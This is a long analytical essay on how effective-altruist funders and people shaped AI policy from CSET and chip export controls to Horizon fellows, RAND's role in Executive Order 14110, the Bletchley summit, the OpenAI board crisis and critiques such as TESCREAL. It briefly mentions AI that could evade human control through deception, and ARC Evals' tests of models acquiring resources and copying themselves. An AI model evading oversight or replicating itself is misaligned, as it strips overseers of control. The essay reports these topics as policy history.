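Several people from CSET had joined the administration by then. Matheny held a senior technology post in the White House until he left for RAND, a few months before the rule came out. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, ran the technology office of the National Security Council, and Buchanan and Khan also took government jobs. Matheny had earlier served on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. In its final report of March 2021, the commission told the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making chips and to coordinate equipment controls with allies.

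But American officials had wanted to restrict China's access to chips years before CSET existed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying several Chinese supercomputer centres, which officials linked to work on nuclear weapons. The Trump administration cut Huawei off from advanced chips, pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The Commerce Department's explanation of the 2022 rule cited weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses, but didn't mention the risk of AI escaping human control.

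Campos and Schiff write that effective altruists judge a grant by comparing what happened after it with what would have happened without it. If ten other teams are already pursuing the same research, funding one more may change little. By that standard, Open Philanthropy's grants probably did not cause the export controls, because defence officials, members of both parties and a commission with powerful members all wanted to slow China's progress. The grants may well have affected the timing and the details, since CSET had studied which machines China could not make, and people who knew that research worked in the relevant offices. But those people had several reasons to support the rule, and most had careers in national security before they took a salary funded by EA donors.

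It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy should count the rule as a success. A country that is further ahead can spend more time on safety, which is a reason to want the controls. But the controls could also push China to build its own chip industry and make an agreement between the two countries harder to reach. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it feared a "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority", and a policy for keeping China behind could easily become that. Muehlhauser had described this sign uncertainty two years earlier. By the following year, some groups in the movement had decided in favour of the controls. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several new organisations, most of them linked to EA, had opened in the capital and that some wanted even tighter limits.

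### Anthropic's first investors

Donors close to effective altruism also invested in Anthropic, a company building advanced AI that Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. That May, Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round led by Tallinn, with Moskovitz among the other investors. In April 2022 it announced another $580 million in a round led by Bankman-Fried, whose businesses provided about $500 million.

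This was a lot of money for a company with no product on sale, and it came mostly from people who worried about AI. They could hope that a laboratory led by cautious researchers would do better safety work than its rivals and set an example for them. But their money might also speed up the race between companies, as with the OpenAI grant. Campos and Schiff report that the community has never agreed on whether such companies do more good than harm.

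The early investors' share of Anthropic's funding shrank as the company grew. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, says that Anthropic had raised over $7 billion. The first two rounds make up about a tenth of that, and ordinary investors and large technology companies supplied most of the rest. Early money can still matter more than its share suggests, because a new company without it may never attract other investors.

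In 2024, the administrators of the bankrupt FTX sold Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic for more than $1.3 billion. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors.

### Bankman-Fried in politics

Bankman-Fried spent money on politics far faster than Open Philanthropy did. His publicly disclosed donations for the 2022 American elections came to about $40 million, nearly all of it to Democrats and groups that supported them. He later said he had given Republicans about as much through channels that hid his name. His colleague Ryan Salame gave Republicans over $20 million and afterwards pleaded guilty to breaking campaign finance law.

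Most of his open spending went through Protect Our Future, a group that promised to support candidates who would prevent the next pandemic. It spent the most on Carrick Flynn, who had co-written the chip paper and was running for Congress in a new district in Oregon. Flynn had worked at CSET and the Future of Humanity Institute, and many effective altruists gave to his campaign or travelled to Oregon to knock on doors for him. Like the group, he campaigned mainly on pandemics. Few voters had heard of AI risk in early 2022, and Covid-19 had killed about a million Americans.

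Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million to help Flynn win the Democratic primary, nearly as much as CSET's first grant provided per year. In May 2022 he lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who received about twice as many votes. Flynn's opponents had attacked him as a newcomer backed by a cryptocurrency billionaire, so the advertising probably drove away some of the voters it was meant to win over.

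The defeat shows a weakness in applying the movement's methods to elections. An open seat in a small primary can look neglected and tractable, but voters could see where the money came from, and many objected to it. CSET had avoided this problem because officials could judge its reports by their quality, and most had no reason to ask who paid.

### What the collapse cost

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars in customer deposits to cover losses and pay for investments, property and political donations, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The staff of his Future Fund had resigned the day before the filing and warned that they would probably be unable to pay many of the grants they had promised.

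The fund had existed for only nine months but was already a major source of money for AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it gave the field about $32 million between February and August. At that pace, it would have nearly matched Open Philanthropy's 2022 AI grants over a full year. Many recipients had to return grants from the three months before the bankruptcy, and Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX that year.

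Other donors did not make up the whole loss. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* projected that the movement's major funders would spend less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding those for testing AI models, fell from $62 million to $43 million, according to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. Besides the loss of FTX money, a sharp fall in Meta's share price in 2022 contributed to the decline by wiping out much of Moskovitz's fortune. Tallinn's fund, by contrast, spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023.

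The damage to the movement's standing is harder to measure. Bankman-Fried had said for years that he was making money to give it away, and MacAskill had encouraged him to do so when Bankman-Fried was a student. After the collapse, critics asked whether a movement that judges actions by their results had given him an excuse for fraud. MacAskill replied that he had always warned against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. In March 2023, Time reported that several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. This charge was more damaging because it concerned what particular people had known and done, and could not be rebutted with arguments about moral philosophy.

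People who worked on AI policy now had a reason to avoid the effective altruism label. One of them, Daniel Colson, had once helped run a project to start effective altruism groups at every college. In 2023 he founded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which warned lawmakers about superintelligence. Matsakis reported that Colson had recently tried to distance himself from the movement.

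## 2023: Washington, London and the OpenAI board

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Effective altruists had by then spent years funding work on the dangers of AI. Within a year of the release, officials in Washington and London were drawing up tests for dangers that only a few small organisations had studied in 2015.

### Two open letters

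The Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, published the first of two open letters on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Hendrix 2023).

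Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute but not the main one, according to a correction to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Matsakis noted that Open Philanthropy had also given it money. The institute did not depend on either donor, because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, had given it cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million in 2021. Four researchers whose work the letter cited told Reuters they had concerns about the letter.

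No leading laboratory paused, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for Time, he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". A Fox News reporter read this out to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, who laughed and remarked on his delivery, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. She said that the White House had seen the letter, understood the concerns and had a "comprehensive process" in place. She also mentioned the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights from the previous October, which dealt with matters such as discrimination and privacy and did not address extinction.

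European lawmakers took the letter more seriously. Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied on 17 April (Inquirer News, *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI*, 2023). Their reply, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause. The Act had been meant to cover particular high-risk uses of AI. The twelve, who ranged from conservatives to Greens, now promised to add rules for foundation models, the general systems that people adapt to many purposes. They also asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a world summit.

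The Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's organisation, published the second letter on 30 May. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million in late 2022. The letter was a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google.

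The heads of three rival companies could all sign the sentence because it did not oblige them to do anything. It is better evidence of their beliefs than the vague open letter of 2015, because signing it meant accepting that AI might cause human extinction. It does not show how likely they thought extinction was, or what they would give up to prevent it.

This time, nobody laughed when a reporter raised the statement at the White House. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". In September von der Leyen read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament.

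### How a Horizon fellowship works

Few congressional offices employed anyone who understood machine learning, so members who wanted to respond to such warnings needed help. Some of it came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who had contracted for OpenAI for a few months and then helped to launch CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that he kept meeting technical experts whom CSET could not risk hiring because they had no policy experience. Few programmes would train them.

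Open Philanthropy agreed to try his idea and housed the programme until Horizon became a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for the first class, or about $191,000 for each of 15 fellows.

Open Philanthropy wanted applicants with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society, but did not require policy experience. They submitted a CV, two short essays and a statement of motivation explaining how their plans aligned with the funder's goals. Successful applicants trained part-time for eight weeks, at about seven hours a week, and spent a weekend in Washington. They then had two months to persuade a federal agency or a think tank to take them, and had to leave the programme if they failed. Those seeking placements in Congress instead had three weeks of full-time training and three weeks of interviews.

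The host gets a full-time employee without paying the salary, which makes fellows easy to place. In 2020 TechCongress, an older, similar programme, received seven offers for each of its fellows. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, plus help with health insurance. He kept pay well below what technology companies offered because he wanted people who would stay in government on a government salary.

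Placements last up to two years. Host organisations decide what fellows work on, and Horizon says it does not send fellows to particular offices or take positions on policy. Its fundraising rules require it to turn down donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain specific policies. But fellows may work on subjects that matter to Horizon's donors, and some ethics experts thought this should not be allowed.

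According to the biographies that Open Philanthropy published in 2022, ten of the 15 fellows in the first class went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate, so the class was less concentrated in Congress than later coverage might suggest. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. At least three had worked at organisations close to effective altruism, such as the Future of Humanity Institute. One of the others had been an organiser for the civil rights group Data for Black Lives, and another was a computer scientist who had studied fairness in algorithms. The programme has since grown, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts the number of fellows and alumni at more than 100.

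### What Politico reported in October

On 13 October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the Horizon fellowship a political issue. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of defence, homeland security and state.

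The critics Politico quoted feared these advisers would distract Congress from the harms AI was already causing. They also saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that the money passed through an institute whose name gave no indication of who the donor was. He asked how people would react if a pro-Israel lobby group paid for foreign policy advisers in the same way.

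Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the funder had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. He called it "misguided" to suggest that money motivated the funder or its grantees, and said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. These replies make personal greed an unlikely motive, but they do not fully answer Stretton's objection, because a funder can have a strong interest in a law without hoping to profit from it.

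Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. This is hard to reconcile with an early document about the programme, last updated in August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview, and the mixed backgrounds of the first class support that. Most likely, nobody had to pass a test of belief, but the advertisement and application form attracted people who already shared the funder's concerns.

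The congressional offices said they were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided policy and senior staff always supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee, which had hired its fellow permanently, said most of the fellow's work had concerned a law on chips and science. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not answer. Congress never passed Blumenthal's plan, so even a fellow who helped draft it would have had little effect on the law.

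Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune a few days later that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. That overstates the secrecy, since the fellows' names and host offices were on public websites. Horizon was less open about its funding. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much still came from Open Philanthropy, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy only that it was one of several funders. Good Ventures, the foundation of the same couple, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

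According to the same article, Horizon had by then placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Horizon's profiles described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had supported export controls, and another who had studied them at the Commerce Department. Both were offered permanent government jobs. A person close to the institute said that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

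### RAND and Biden's executive order

Politico's October article also described a RAND Corporation proposal for licensing advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on advanced AI and biosecurity. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had worked in the Biden White House with Jason Matheny, now RAND's chief executive. That April, Alstott emailed the detailed proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of organisations founded by the creator of eBay. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said that the proposal was unfinished and that strict rules prevented funders from influencing RAND's work.

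Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its fourth section, on safety and security, used a law from the Korean War to make companies tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and share the results of their safety tests. Training GPT-3 had taken about a three-hundredth as many operations. Cotra's 2022 correction implies roughly 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, so a training run at the threshold would cost about $100 million. No publicly known model in October 2023 was large enough, so the rule applied to the next generation. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model might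 help someone design a pathogen.

The concerns of AI safety researchers appear clearly in the order. It describes a "dual-use foundation model", the kind these rules cover, as one that could, for example, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

Politico reported in December that RAND had helped to write the order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, summarised the article in a hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Politico, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in the order's fourth section. Matheny had told colleagues at an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had informed an executive action expected the following week. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations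 for some provisions.

Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. This overlap is weaker evidence than the drafts, because other people were making similar proposals. For example, seven AI companies had promised the White House in July to have outsiders test their models. In the rest of his letter, Cruz treats the order as a plan to censor conservatives, but he offers little evidence that RAND intended this.

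Still, the evidence that RAND influenced the reporting rules is fairly strong, since it includes Matheny's own words. It's less clear whether that influence should be attributed to effective altruism. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that the movement's ideas were not "particularly helpful" for AI policy, and that RAND was a bad place to push an ideology because its staff disagreed so much. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said that officials had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. But another of Politico's sources, an anonymous biosecurity researcher, called the movement's funders "an epic infiltration".

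Ben Buchanan, the former CSET researcher, was by then Biden's special adviser on AI and worked on the order. He had first joined the White House in 2021, when Matheny recruited him under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Critics later described the arrangement as a way for donors to pay for public officials. But according to the documents behind the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown paid Buchanan and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so in his case taxpayers bore the cost. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff.

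Most of the order had little to do with the movement's aims. Biden told agencies to stop algorithms from discriminating against tenants, benefit claimants and defendants, and to protect workers, patients and people's privacy. He also ordered work on labelling AI-generated images, and told every major agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Civil rights groups and the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had called for much of this. The order also made it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas, which researchers at CSET had recommended. It did not include the licensing system that Alstott and Matheny wanted, so a company that reported its plans could go ahead with them.

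Biden had his own reasons for concern. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the work, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. The reporting rules lasted until Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The British taskforce and Bletchley Park

In Britain, people worried about catastrophic risks gained more direct influence, because the government hired them. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". His government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, more than Open Philanthropy's AI grants for all of 2022. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, to lead the taskforce, and he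 agreed to steps to manage his conflicts of interest. Two months before his appointment, he had called for slowing the race to "God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay.

When Hogarth arrived, his department had one full-time researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. He recruited Yarin Gal, a professor at Oxford, as research director. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped plan the research. Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and then OpenAI, joined in the autumn. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a team at Twitter that studied harm from the company's algorithms, also joined that autumn. The taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, also worked with outside groups, including the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals. ARC Evals tested whether AI models could acquire resources and copy themselves.

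Politico wrote that October that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The makeup of the taskforce's advisory board only partly supports this. One member, Paul Christiano, had founded the Open Philanthropy-funded organisation that ran ARC Evals. Another, Bengio, had received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2017 but had made his career in mainstream research. The others included the head of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser and a senior doctor. The movement had more influence among the researchers and partner groups, because many of the people who knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities had trained or worked with its funding.

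Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in something after it left the European Union, and a summit on AI safety suited that aim. He held it on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed bias, privacy and fairness among the problems to address. Several leading companies made a voluntary agreement to let governments test new models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the governments asked Bengio to lead a report on the science of AI risk.

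The American delegation wanted a broader agenda. Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI risks as "threats to humanity as a whole, as well as threats to individuals", communities and institutions. Her speech in London that week gave examples such as a patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Her government announced its own AI safety institute at the same time. So both governments accepted that they should test for catastrophic dangers, but Britain had organised its summit mainly around them.

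### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Two weeks after the summit, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The company was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman. Two had clear ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, and had joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky gave up the seat he had taken when Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried about AI safety but was not part of the movement. The fourth was Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.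 VentureBeat reported that all the directors from outside the company had EA connections, but D'Angelo's best-documented connection, a seat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, shows at most that he and Moskovitz were acquainted.

Many people in Silicon Valley nevertheless blamed the movement. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote of the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By 22 November Altman had agreed to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

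Some evidence fits the idea of an "EA coup". A few weeks before the dismissal, Toner published a paper with colleagues at CSET that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution. Altman complained to her about it, and then talked to other directors about removing her. During the crisis, executives warned the board that the company might collapse, and Toner reportedly answered that this could be consistent with its mission. The directors also approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. Sutskever testified in 2025 that Toner had seemed to him the most supportive of a merger.

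The complaints against Altman, however, came largely from his own executives. In the same testimony, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had no known role in effective altruism. Without Sutskever and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley would have had only two of the board's six votes.

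Toner gave her account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors that he owned OpenAI's investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Only the last complaint concerned safety, and it was that the directors could not trust what he told them. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, had written during the crisis that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

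In March 2024, a law firm that OpenAI had hired to investigate similarly found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The company published only a summary, and Altman was already back in charge, so the finding deserves less weight than one from an outside inquiry would. But it is consistent with the accounts of Shear and Toner, who had no reason to protect him.

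Toner's and McCauley's views about AI may still have affected their votes. A director who thinks a company may build something that could kill everyone has more reason than most to worry when its chief executive misleads the board. That would explain why the two were willing to risk the company's future, though not why Sutskever and Murati had collected the evidence. After Toner and McCauley left, nobody with clear ties to the movement remained on the board that Karnofsky had joined in 2017.

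## Whether extinction warnings crowded out other harms or served AI firms

By the end of 2023, warnings about extinction had reached presidents and prime ministers. Many people who study the harm AI does today thought this was a mistake. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

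### Attention to present harms

These critics are concerned about harms that are already happening. In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Wang notes that employers have used hiring algorithms that discriminate against women and racial minorities, and that governments have automated social services in ways that hurt poor people. Other harms include surveillance, election misinformation and bad conditions for the workers who label data for AI companies.

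Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias and founded the research institute DAIR, described her experience in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). More than ten years earlier, someone back from an effective altruism conference had told her that the investor Peter Thiel gave the main speech and urged people to work on AI to save the world. She found this ridiculous, but people who thought that way were then on the fringe of her field and she could avoid them. By 2023 she saw them behind much of the field's funding and some of its largest companies, and felt that "they're actually preventing me from doing my job".

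AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, gives the most careful version of the complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks deserve attention but object to how longtermists compare them with other problems. They argue that once a calculation includes an almost unlimited number of future people, no harm that affects only people alive today can outweigh the risk of extinction. The calculation also leaves out rights and dignity, because they can't be quantified. Research on present and future harms could in principle support each other, but anyone who reasons this way will always put extinction first.

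Loi and colleagues also distrust the probabilities. Estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030 come from expert opinions about something that has never happened, not from repeated trials like coin tosses. They also suspect that longtermists overlook dangers with more complicated causes. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might fail to cooperate against threats to human survival as a result.

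This is a good objection to Bostrom's 2003 argument, but it is weaker against people who fear that AI will kill everyone now alive. The movement's donors also don't follow the calculation to its conclusion. The writer Ozy Brennan points out in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Open Philanthropy divides its money between causes that help people now and causes that mainly affect the future. The AI safety grants that Loi and colleagues cite as evidence of misplaced priorities were a small part of its giving.

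Whether the spending crowded anything out depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent. Moskovitz and Tuna would probably have spent it on pandemics or malaria, not on audits of hiring software. But some resources are shared, such as government research budgets, newspaper space and the time of the few congressional staff who understand AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the two camps disagree even about whether safety research has more money and influence than work on present harms, and about how far one side's gain is the other's loss.

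Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps, despite their quarrels, both distrust technology companies, want strong regulation and support many of the same proposals. The camps disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think this nearly impossible will see time spent on it as wasted, while those who think it likely may feel that working only on bias ignores a much larger danger.

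### The survey experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the complaint. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

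One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened.

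Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall, and in the first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third study, every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

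One result from the second study does suggest crowding out. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and because that many tests will produce some effects by chance, they applied a correction. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In the third study, the impact rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

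The third study deserves more weight, because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But it included no Britons, so it cannot rule out an effect among the British half of the second study's sample. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of months of news coverage.

A more basic limit is that participants can report high levels of worry about both extinction and discrimination, whereas legislators and foundations must divide limited time and money between them. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that frightening headlines do not make the public indifferent to bias, but they did not study legislators or funders, whose choices matter more to critics such as Gebru and AlgorithmWatch.

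The best available evidence on whether extinction warnings crowded out other harms for legislators is what governments produced afterward, and it is mixed. Biden's executive order dealt mostly with present concerns. The Bletchley Park summit is a better example of crowding out. Vice President Harris challenged the British hosts' focus on catastrophe. When a woman's abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?"

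Wang shows how the word "safety" can hide such a choice. In the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, "safety" included protection from discriminatory systems, while in California's 2024 bill SB 1047 it meant preventing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Legislators who pass a law on "AI safety" may therefore believe it covers both kinds of harm when it covers only one.

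### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru also criticizes the origins of these ideas, an argument she developed with the philosopher Émile Torres, who had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Torres explains in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the two were writing a paper about the beliefs behind the race to build AGI and kept having to list the same seven. They shortened the list to TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

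Transhumanists want to use technology to give people abilities far beyond those of any human today, including very long or endless lives. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists had similar hopes but put more emphasis on superhuman machines or settling space. Torres argues that rationalists and effective altruists grew out of these circles, and that longtermists then gave the project a moral justification by arguing that the future could contain vast numbers of happy people, many of them digital.

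Gebru and Torres trace this hope to eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists tried to change the human population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Some also imagined going beyond the human species. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Genetic engineering later made it seem possible to alter people within a single generation, and modern transhumanists took up that possibility in the late 1980s and 1990s. Gebru and Torres see AGI as the latest plan for creating a superior being. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* describes the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI as "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition".

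They also argue that the old prejudices survived. Torres found an email to an Extropian mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for a racial slur in the email but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. He had also listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than others until humanity became "less brainy". These remarks are damaging evidence about Bostrom, whose writing many effective altruists admire, but much weaker evidence about everyone who worries about AI.

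Critics reply that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* calls the argument a genetic fallacy and compares it to calling someone a eugenicist because their great-great-grandfather was one. Huxley's career is not evidence about whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, so that question has to be examined directly.

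The reply does not refute Gebru and Torres's whole thesis, because they were mainly asking why people want to build AGI. Someone's intellectual background is relevant to their motives. It can also be a reason to check their claims more carefully, particularly when outsiders cannot see the evidence, as with Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, but it does not show that the forecast was wrong.

The fear also has other origins. In 1960, decades before the first Extropian mailing list, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that capable machines might come to dominate humans, as Wang recalls. Mainstream AI researchers such as Bengio and Hinton also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

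The label also covers so many people, with such different views, that it is little help in predicting what any of them would do in office. Torres applies it to anyone connected with more than one of the seven beliefs, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried. It fits both Yudkowsky, who thinks governments should stop AI development, by military force if necessary, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who once used the word in his Twitter profile and thinks that developing AI is a moral duty.

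Brennan thinks it can still be useful to outsiders. A medieval peasant who heard Democrats and Republicans arguing would notice how much they agreed on, such as choosing leaders by vote. Likewise, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that machines can match human minds and that AI will largely decide humanity's future. But many people take part in a debate without holding all its usual assumptions. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become immortal or settle other stars.

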